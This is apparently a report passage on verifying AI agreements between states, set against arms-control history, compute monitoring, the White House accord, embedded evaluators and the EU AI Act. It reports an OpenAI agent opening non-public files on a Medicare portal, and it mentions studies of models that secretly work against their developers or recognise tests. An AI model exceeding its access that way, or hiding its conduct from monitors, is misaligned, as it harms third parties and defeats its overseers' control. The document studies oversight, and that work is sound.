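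Baker and colleagues concede that states could probably evade the three technical approaches until researchers make substantial progress. The three that rely on people could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret training run has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 64 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent if ten know. The 2 per cent rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, whereas one well-publicised punishment could silence everyone.

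Financial rewards can make people more likely to report violations. Wasil and colleagues describe the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In one case against the bank Merrill Lynch, three people shared $83 million. A state could still keep its engineers away from foreign inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. Engineers do not attract suspicion by going to an interview they have to attend.

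### Two assessments and a few pilots

The Oxford group studied five families of possible AI agreements and describes itself as cautiously optimistic. It thinks checking the content of calculations is already possible on a limited scale, when the data is not very sensitive, using confidential computing. This feature of recent Nvidia chips lets a program run on data without revealing it. For the most sensitive data, the group expects that building a system for these checks may take a few years of intense effort.

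The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports much wider disagreement about verification hardware for use between states. The most optimistic experts estimated that producing it at scale would take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. The Board suggests starting with self-reporting and tamper-resistant records. Companies would announce large training runs in advance, and firms that rent out chips would check for the announcement before granting access. This would catch a company that carelessly failed to announce a run on rented chips, but not one that used its own chips without announcing the run.

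The most advanced demonstration so far involved the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. According to *AI Verification* (Harack 2026), all parties could inspect the code before it ran on their private data, and none had to reveal that data to the others. Harack thinks companies and oversight bodies could use the method at scale today. But he warns that industry did not design confidential computing to withstand a state like the United States or China, and that relying on it against either might be foolhardy.

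The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026). A startup, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. Altmann's black boxes have never been tested this way. Neither project appears to have published detection or false alarm rates, so it is not yet possible to estimate how often these methods would catch cheating.

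### What compute records leave out

A chip performs the same operations whether a model is learning to assess storm damage for insurers or to find targets for an air force. Records of compute can show how much calculation a company did, but not its purpose, which depends on the data, the contracts and people's intentions. Even repeating the entire training run would reveal only what the model learned from, and a model trained on harmless data may still be useful to an army.

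Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because companies keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. If better methods halved the compute needed every eight months, a model that required 10^26 FLOP when governments signed an agreement would require 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP two years later. Inspectors could verify compliance with an unchanged limit while the models below it became more powerful. Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, but would then have to watch many more companies.

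Compute used after training causes a similar problem. A finished model often gives better answers if it can spend longer on each question, and the limit in the example does not count that compute. Companies also improve models by having them attempt many tasks and training them on the attempts that succeed. Much of that work is generating answers, so its power use may look like that of serving customers. A company that copies or steals a finished model has no training run to record.

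Baker and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that even if inspectors could prove that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, somebody would still have to work out whether the limit dealt with the danger. The usual answer is to test the model as well, which is difficult when models recognise tests. To answer such questions, governments would need people who can look inside the companies, and the companies have recently promised to admit some.

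### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, under which each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and ensure that the models do not get into technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator are to check the controls and report to a board committee, which is to see that the company fixes any problems.

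The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire the external auditor by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, which is also the deadline for minimum standards for their internal controls.

It should be easy to find out whether each company has hired an auditor, but it is less clear what the auditor's approval would be worth. The accord asks for an assessment of whether the controls are "operating as intended", and so far each company decides what its own controls are intended to do. An auditor could truthfully approve an alarm that catches only the most obvious misconduct, if that is all the company meant it to catch. The minimum standards may limit this discretion, but the companies are to develop those themselves. Business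 Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

The four commitments also do not specify which records the auditor may see. An adverse finding goes to the board committee, but the accord does not require the company to publish it and sets no penalty for ignoring it. The signatories did write that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

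### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The two companies have since kept these pledges in rather different ways.

Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what the company removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team, according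 to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, the evaluation work closest to traditional arms control.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests,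 and Goodfire will study the internal activity of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

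Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. He writes that the assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. His criticism seems fair given the wording he quotes. "Employee-level access" is specific enough to test, and an assessor who can see one training run has less access than most employees working on safety would need. OpenAI has presented the agreements as a first phase, so it may still keep the promise.

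Evaluators also depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. The companies choose them, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

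How companies treat staff who talk to outsiders also affects verification. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak, which would limit what evaluators can learn from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

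An evaluator can still reach an unwelcome conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report about AI systems that automate research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR published this finding, which suggests that it is independent and that Anthropic is willing to be criticised, but nothing obliged Anthropic to change its plans.

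A team of six also cannot read everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents, and that large banks have bigger teams of resident examiners. Krell doesn't mention the more important difference, that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give the bank orders.

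### Laws with audits and fines

Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028 under SB 315, a law that Anthropic supported. Refusing an audit will then be illegal, whereas a company that dismisses its auditor under the White House accord only breaks a promise. How useful the audits are will depend on how much the auditors can see. If they mainly compare a company's conduct with its written safety procedures, they may learn whether it followed the procedures, but not whether the procedures were any good.

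The European Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that may extend to the source code. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

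The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach in about 29 days. The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

The Commission's arrangement is the closest of these to arms control inspection, because the company does not choose the inspector and can lose money or access to a market if the findings are adverse. But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Commission could examine a company's public model closely but have no right to see a version that the company had adapted for an army.

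Amodei now wants the United States to go beyond transparency laws. According to The Decoder, he has called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation authorities can ground unsafe aircraft. Under such a law, a finding like METR's could delay a release.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia in September. The incident would have been hard for any outside monitor to detect in June or July, because the company itself did not know about it and nobody there seems to have been hiding anything.

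Chip counts and power meters would not have revealed what the agent was doing. It was doing the kind of work that OpenAI's chips do all day, and one session among millions has no noticeable effect on power use. Whistleblowers and honest answers in interviews would not have revealed it either, because no one had noticed it.

Network taps would have captured the traffic, but someone would have needed a reason to look at it. If the agent had opened the files in a single session, inspectors who re-examined one session in 10,000 would almost certainly have missed it. Even if they had picked that session, they would have had to recognise that the files were not public. Hashed records would have been much more useful after August. Australia could then have asked for the original traffic, checked it against hashes from June, and established which files the agent opened without relying on OpenAI's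 word.

Embedded evaluators might have done better, because they can decide for themselves what to look for in the records. METR's assignment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour that the company's monitors missed, but only in one training run. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to study internal incidents. An evaluator allowed to do so, with access to the agents' logs, could perhaps have found the session in July, but only if the logs were complete and somebody happened to search for agents where they did not belong.

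The accord's signatories promise to ensure that their models do not get into technical systems in unintended ways, and an external auditor is supposed to assess whether detection works. The auditor could have tested this by planting harmless incidents and timing how long the company took to notice them. If the company had regularly taken two months, that would have been a serious finding about its monitoring, even if the auditor had known nothing about the Medicare incident.

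In June, the portal's operator was the outsider best placed to know, because its access records could have shown that someone had opened the files. It did not need OpenAI's permission to check them, just as the researchers who measured Volkswagen's exhaust on the road did not need Volkswagen's. But without OpenAI's records, the operator might not have been able to tell that the visitor was an AI agent, or whose agent it was. A system that matched reports from the owners of affected computers with companies' hashed logs could combine the two kinds of evidence, but only for incidents that leave a trace outside the company.

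The period between August and September is simpler because people at OpenAI knew by then. A rule could require companies to inform an affected government within, say, five days of discovering an incident. To check compliance, an outsider would have to establish when the company found out, using internal messages and what staff remember. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to read the messages and talk to staff. OpenAI's assessors cannot read its Slack messages, and Apollo needs the company's confirmation or independent proof before it can publish what employees say.

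## How much certainty is enough, and what it costs in secrecy

No inspection of a drone, an attack recording or a data centre can rule out every breach, so governments that want an agreement have to decide how much doubt to accept and how much to let the other side see. These decisions are hard to separate because access that reassures one side may expose secrets the other needs for its defence.

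### Nitze's standard

Nitze's standard requires verification to reveal a militarily significant breach in time to deny the cheater any benefit. According to Woolf, the United States has often judged treaties this way. The American physicist Allan Krass wrote in *The politics of verification*, part of a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations used nearly the same test, which they called "adequate" verification.

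To apply the standard, a government has to decide which breaches are significant, then estimate how likely its monitors are to detect one and how long detection and response would take.

It is hard to settle how large a violation must be to be significant, even for weapons that people can count. Krass describes a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosive material, under which monitors would not have needed to detect secret production below 1 per cent of the American stockpile a year. That 1 per cent was enough for at least 1,000 warheads. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, said that a president who called this adequate would quite likely end up on the front page of the New York Times.

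Brown had himself defended the SALT II missile treaty by arguing that Soviet cheats were in a "double bind". Cheating on a scale too small for American intelligence to detect would gain them too little to justify the political risk, and if they cheated enough to affect the military balance, the United States would find out in time to act. This argument was reasonable when each side had thousands of warheads, because a few more would have changed little and a secret programme large enough to matter would have needed factories, test flights and crews.

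### A breach that grows overnight

A state that cheats with software may not have to choose between a breach too small to matter militarily and one large enough to detect. It can try a forbidden program on a few drones, which would be hard to detect, and then make the breach militarily significant overnight by updating the whole fleet, with no large effort in between for satellites to notice.

Nitze's requirement about time amounts to this condition:

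time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time until the cheater benefits.

Suppose inspectors check every drone's software once a day. The other government takes three days to decide what an alarm means, and its army needs two days to move its air defences, so the defences may not be in place until six days after a software change. If the cheater can attack on the night of the update, verification fails the standard even though the inspectors detect every change. If the drones had a hardware checkpoint that took two weeks to replace across the fleet, the same inspections would meet the standard.

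The other government could also prepare its response in advance. An army with good defences against autonomous drones needs less warning and would suffer less harm from a secret update. How well verification works may therefore depend as much on those defences as on the inspectors.

Large training runs leave more time to respond. If a run took 29 days and monitors discovered it within the first ten, at least 19 days would remain. But Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, warns in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

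Software also affects an older argument about whether small breaches matter. Krass distinguishes a "substantive" school of American officials and analysts, who cared about breaches that could affect the military balance, from a "legalistic" school, who thought every breach mattered as a sign of bad faith. He prefers the substantive approach because monitors who look for every minor breach will raise more false alarms and start more disputes. In SIPRI's *Conclusion*, he calls timely detection of militarily significant violations the only workable standard. The legalistic view seems stronger for software than it was for missiles, because one altered drone, unlike one extra missile, shows that its owner has a forbidden program that could be copied to the rest of the fleet.

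### The risk of being caught

Verification can also have the weaker aim of making cheating a bad bet. Suppose a state would gain G from a breach that nobody discovered and lose C if it were caught, and that the chance of discovery is d. On average, cheating does not pay if

d × C > (1 − d) × G, which is the same as d > G / (G + C).

A state that would gain 3 points by cheating undetected but lose 7 if caught should not cheat if the chance of discovery is above 30 per cent. If it would lose only a third of a point when caught, the chance would have to be above 90 per cent.

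Krass mentions the same two percentages in discussing a nuclear test ban. A government that wants assurance might demand a 90 per cent chance of detecting a secret test, while a 30 per cent chance might be enough to deter one. He says there is no objective answer to how high the chance should be. This may be because, in the formula, the required chance depends on penalties and gains that no instrument can measure.

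Ifft says that responding effectively to violations is probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. If a state expects no punishment, C is close to zero and even very good monitoring will not deter it. Deterrence is also weak when G is very large, for example if a government thinks a surprise attack with autonomous drones would win a war.

Experts have disagreed about whether monitors should reveal how well they can detect cheating. Krass thinks some secrecy helps, because a potential cheat cannot be sure what others will notice. Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator of SALT II, suspected that the United States was better at monitoring than Moscow believed and that revealing more would have worried Moscow more. For new methods such as network taps on AI chips, publishing good test results would probably deter cheating, but publishing poor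 ones could show a cheat which weaknesses to exploit.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would spy. It offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

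Both sides had already moved a long way. According to SIPRI, the United States had first wanted the right to inspect any unidentified tremor. It later asked for 20 inspections a year, then between 10 and 20, then eight, and finally seven, with an undisclosed fallback of six. The Soviet Union had started by offering none. Throughout, Washington insisted that the number was a technical question, and Moscow that it was political.

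An invented example supports Moscow on that point. Suppose there are 100 unexplained tremors in a year, of which five are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site when they visit one. Three inspections would give them about a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would give them about a 31 per cent chance. Seismologists could calculate these figures and improve them by ruling out the tremors that looked most like earthquakes, but they could not say which figure was enough. By the formula above, a 14 per cent chance would deter a state that expected to lose at least six times what it could gain, and a 31 per cent chance would deter one that expected to lose a little over twice what it could gain.

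The governments never agreed on a number. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so settling on five might not have produced a treaty. The Soviet Union had proposed unmanned seismic stations on the parties' territory, which Krass thinks could have greatly reduced the need for inspections, but the United States did not accept them. That August, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive verification.

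### Genuine doubts and convenient ones

Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how both sides of the test ban debate used technical uncertainty. A state could weaken the seismic signal of an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well a state could use it in secret. That depended on the geology, the construction work and any other traces it left. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult the deception would be and what a state would risk by attempting it.

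Governments have sometimes raised doubts about verification when they disliked the agreement itself. The Reagan administration claimed that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Krass cites an analysis of that claim, which found that many of the officials opposed any such ban. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, wrote that Nixon must have known the demand was unlikely to succeed. The Soviet Union in turn exaggerated its fear of spies. Krass concludes that arguments about verification are often substitutes for arguments about military doctrine and about whether arms control is a good idea.

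American procedure gives doubts about verification extra weight. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the State Department must by law send the Senate a formal assessment of verification with each arms control treaty. Ratification needs a two-thirds vote, so just over a third of senators can block a treaty by saying it leaves too much doubt.

Changing the wording of the standard has done little to settle how much certainty is enough. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with a stricter test of "effective" verification that emphasised on-site inspection. Krass considered the new word mostly symbolic. In 2010 the Obama administration called New START effectively verifiable. DeSutter's *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010) disputed this, although both were judging the same inspections and data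 exchanges. Part of her objection was that cheating would be more dangerous because the United States lacked robust missile defences. That concerns how much a breach would matter, not how likely it is to be detected.

Daley expects similar disputes over AI. Governments would have to agree on the smallest undeclared training run that monitors must be able to detect, how to count a run that several companies share, and when better training methods make a compute limit obsolete. Some objections will reveal real defects, and others will be attempts to block the agreement. He proposes testing the doubts before negotiators take fixed positions, with agreed assumptions about the cheater, open funding, independent replication and published margins of error. A panel with security clearances could handle tests that might teach someone how to cheat. He accepts that this would not remove politics, but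 it would make it harder to invent a new technical controversy whenever agreement was close.

### Enough for one side and safe for the other

The Soviet fear of spies also had a factual basis. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country's aircraft could photograph the other's territory. The plan would have reduced the fear of surprise attack, but it would also have given American bombers the accurate target data they lacked. The Soviet Union rejected it. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* gives missile telemetry as a later example. The data that helped check a treaty limit on a missile's carrying weight also helped estimate its accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. In SIPRI's *Introduction*, Krass writes that it is virtually impossible to design a monitoring device that picks up only the information it is meant to collect.

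Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough transparency to judge whether a rival is complying, but, in Daley's summary, the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement needs a level of access that lets one side judge compliance without endangering the other.

A simple model shows when no such level exists. Let a be the share of a site that inspectors may see, and r the chance that they recognise a breach when they see it. If the breach could be anywhere on the site, they discover it with probability a × r. Let V be the damage to the inspected state if the inspectors saw everything, and B the benefit it expects from the agreement. The two conditions are

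a × r ≥ 0.3, so that inspection deters the cheat in the earlier example, and

a × V ≤ B, so that the inspected state does not lose more than it gains.

Agreement is possible only if the access needed, 0.3 / r, is no greater than the access the state can tolerate, B / V. The table uses invented figures and a benefit of 5.

| Site | r | V | Access needed | Access tolerated | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
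| Breach easy to recognise, few other secrets | 1 | 10 | 30% | 50% | Yes |
| Breach hard to recognise, few other secrets | 0.5 | 10 | 60% | 50% | No |
| Breach easy to recognise, many other secrets | 1 | 20 | 30% | 25% | No |
| Breach hard to recognise, many other secrets | 0.5 | 20 | 60% | 25% | No |

In the last three rows, both governments may sincerely want the agreement and still find no acceptable inspection. When each state inspects the other, the conditions must hold in both directions, so a single highly secret site could prevent a deal. Better instruments could increase r, and ways of hiding unrelated information could reduce V. A government that came to fear an arms race more would also see a larger benefit B and could tolerate more access.

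### Drones, command software and data centres

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have compared technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the rest of the armed forces. These two scales correspond roughly to r and V. Missile silos are easy to recognise and stand apart from other activities. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain valuable commercial secrets. Daley thinks this helps explain why negotiators struggled to agree on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, though ordinary political disputes also contributed.

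Large armed drones are fairly easy to recognise by their weapons and are mostly at military bases, but small ones are much more like civilian models. If a rule concerns autonomy, inspectors have to look at the software, which could also reveal how the drone recognises targets or resists jamming. Separate inspection zones would help protect secrets and increase certainty, because inspectors would see less of the drone and have a simpler program to check.

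Command software is probably the hardest case to verify. The same language model could be used both to summarise supply reports and to rank targets. To find out how it was being used, inspectors would have to see the orders, intelligence and war plans it handled, and few governments would allow that under any agreement.

Large data centres are easy to find, but Daley writes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The difficulty and sensitivity of inspecting a data centre therefore depend on the rule being verified. Inspectors have to recognise and count chips to verify a limit on their number, but to verify a ban on training models for military use they have to learn the purpose of the work, which is harder to determine and much more sensitive.

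### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley's main claim is that progress on one AI verification problem can worsen another. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. Both could train whatever they liked, but each would have warning of what the other was doing. A joint technical body would compare signed reports of chip use with chip inventories and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

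Even limited reports could reveal a great deal over time. Regular confirmations that a cluster had followed the rules might show how often a laboratory ran large experiments, and records of failures might show how reliable a country's computing was. Analysts could combine these with satellite images, power use, hiring and scientific publications. They could also store the reports and study them later with better AI, so the inspected state has to consider what that AI might infer.

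A state that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. AI may speed up this cycle because the same analysis that finds a forbidden training run can also extract more secrets from permitted ones. Daley concludes that technically stronger monitoring can leave less room for agreement.

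Krass described a similar problem in relations between people. In a psychological experiment, supervisors watched one student closely and could not easily watch another, and both students produced the same amount of work. When the supervisors later had to choose whom to watch, almost all of them trusted the student they had not been watching. They suspected the other had worked only because someone was watching. States may behave differently from people in an experiment, but years of clean inspections could also leave a government thinking its rival complies only because of the inspectors.

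The history of satellites shows that better monitoring does not always have this effect. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and at first it called photographic satellites illegal too. It dropped its objection in 1963, although the photographs helped the United States choose nuclear targets. Krass thinks the most likely explanation is that the Soviet Union realised it would benefit equally from its own satellites. Satellite photography then made large missile treaties possible.

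The Soviet Union began encrypting its missile test data, or telemetry, in the 1970s, after learning through espionage how much American satellites could collect, and the encryption became a serious dispute between the two governments. Krass suggests that states came to accept satellite photography partly because they could not easily stop it, whereas they could encrypt a radio signal. Records of what a chip has calculated are more like telemetry, since the owner can withhold or falsify them, while the size and power supply of a data centre are more like missile silos, which are harder to hide. Daley's cycle therefore seems more likely under agreements that depend on what chips compute than under limits on chips and buildings.

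His argument also assumes that both governments want warning. He acknowledges that a country that expects a lasting advantage from a lead in AI would have little reason to share its plans, and no verification method can make it want to share them.

### Revealing less

Daley's remedy is filterability, the ability to separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, so it does not have to rely on their promise to ignore its secrets. Engineers should also test what an opponent could learn by asking many questions and combining the answers with other data.

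One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a year of weekly reports on whether a data centre had run a large training job would reveal the laboratory's training schedule. Letting inspectors choose the questions would be riskier. If they could ask whether the number of active chips was below any figure, they could halve the range each time and identify any number from 1 to 1,000 in ten answers. The agreement should therefore fix the question and how often inspectors may ask it.

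Daley cites recent work on "minimal disclosure" that demonstrates, in six limited verification tasks, a method for measuring and reducing such leakage. He adds that this work does not show that a whole verification system could protect its secrets from a hostile state. Low leakage in each task would not guarantee low leakage overall, because a state could combine the answers with one another and with what its spies already knew.

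Zero-knowledge proofs offer a stronger guarantee for some questions. They let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear warheads. The owner secretly loads a set of neutron detectors with starting counts, chosen so that every detector should show about the same total, say 1,000, after neutrons pass through a genuine warhead. The inspector sees only the totals and can tell from them whether the warhead matches the expected design, but not what that design is.

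A cheating owner could choose starting counts that made a fake look genuine. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly assigns one set to the suspect warhead and the other to a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Counts that suited the fake would give the wrong totals on the genuine warhead. A cheat who prepared one set for each warhead would have a one in two chance of escaping each round, and about a one in 1,000 chance of escaping ten rounds in a row.

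An AI company could use a mathematical version of the warhead test to prove that a recorded training run stayed below a compute limit without revealing its data or model. For the largest models, producing the proof would currently take far more computing than the training itself. Even a proof that took little computing would cover only the recorded run and could not detect a secret data centre, just as the warhead test cannot detect warheads stored elsewhere. Daley adds that, even with a proof, people would still have to decide how much remaining risk a government should accept and who should judge ambiguous evidence.

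Managed access relies on negotiation instead of mathematics. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit how many buildings inspectors can enter, with the inspectors choosing which ones at random. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. New START's rules for covering warheads worked on the same principle.

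Some of these measures would suit a data centre, where the owner could cover the racks of unrelated customers and let inspectors check serial numbers at random. But inspectors can check the chemicals at a chemical plant with its computers logged off, while at a data centre the computers are what they need to inspect. Under managed access, the two sides can also still argue about whether the owner has hidden too much. Delaying the release of information can protect some secrets that covers cannot, as in the proposal to release attack recordings months later, but it removes the early warning that Nitze's standard requires.

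### Baker's comparison with nuclear verification

Baker is more optimistic about verifying rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips. He compared the main difficulties with those that negotiators faced over nuclear weapons, and concluded that each would be manageable after certain preparations. He calls a difficulty manageable if states adopted a nuclear verification system that faced a similar or greater one, and that system worked.

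He bases this partly on the record of nuclear verification systems. He looked at the strongest widely used system for each of three purposes: stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and banning tests. He found no known major failures. The systems had detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile.

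Secrecy was a problem for nuclear arms control too, but nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. They also let foreign inspectors come close to sensitive equipment. Baker argues that disclosing the location of a data centre should be no harder to accept, and that secure ways of checking chips could address most of the remaining concerns, though he thinks developing them will take substantial research.

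His rough calculations suggest that inspecting large AI data centres would be about as expensive and disruptive as international nuclear inspections, or less so. He assumes that the rules cover only development that needs a great deal of computing, and that developers cannot get round them with small clusters of ordinary chips. He concedes that states may tolerate less expense and disruption for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security tended to be a low priority when he wrote in 2023. Governments probably take it more seriously now.

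The absence of known major failures is encouraging but hard to interpret, since successful cheating would not appear in the record. It also depends on which failures count as major. The United States learned about the SS-23 missiles in East Germany from an announcement, not an inspection. But critics can take the point about undetected cheating too far. Krass quotes an American analyst who said, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass replies that this is true by definition, and that someone who treats it as evidence of cheating will never accept any treaty.

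The sharper disagreement with Daley is about whether governments can solve the problems one at a time. Baker compares each problem (secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents) separately with its nuclear equivalent. If Daley is right, a chip sensor that solved the detection problem could make the secrecy problem worse, and the separate comparisons would be too favourable. But nuclear negotiators also faced these problems together. American and Soviet officials did find inspections that revealed enough about missiles without revealing too much about warheads, though it took decades.

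AI developers change their methods faster than states replaced missiles, so negotiators may have less time. Daley wants tests in short cycles, because the Group of Scientific Experts needed two decades to prepare for the test ban. Baker and Daley both recommend developing privacy-preserving checks before a treaty exists. A joint trial of one method could provide some evidence about which of them is right, if engineers measured how many breaches it detected and how much other information it revealed.
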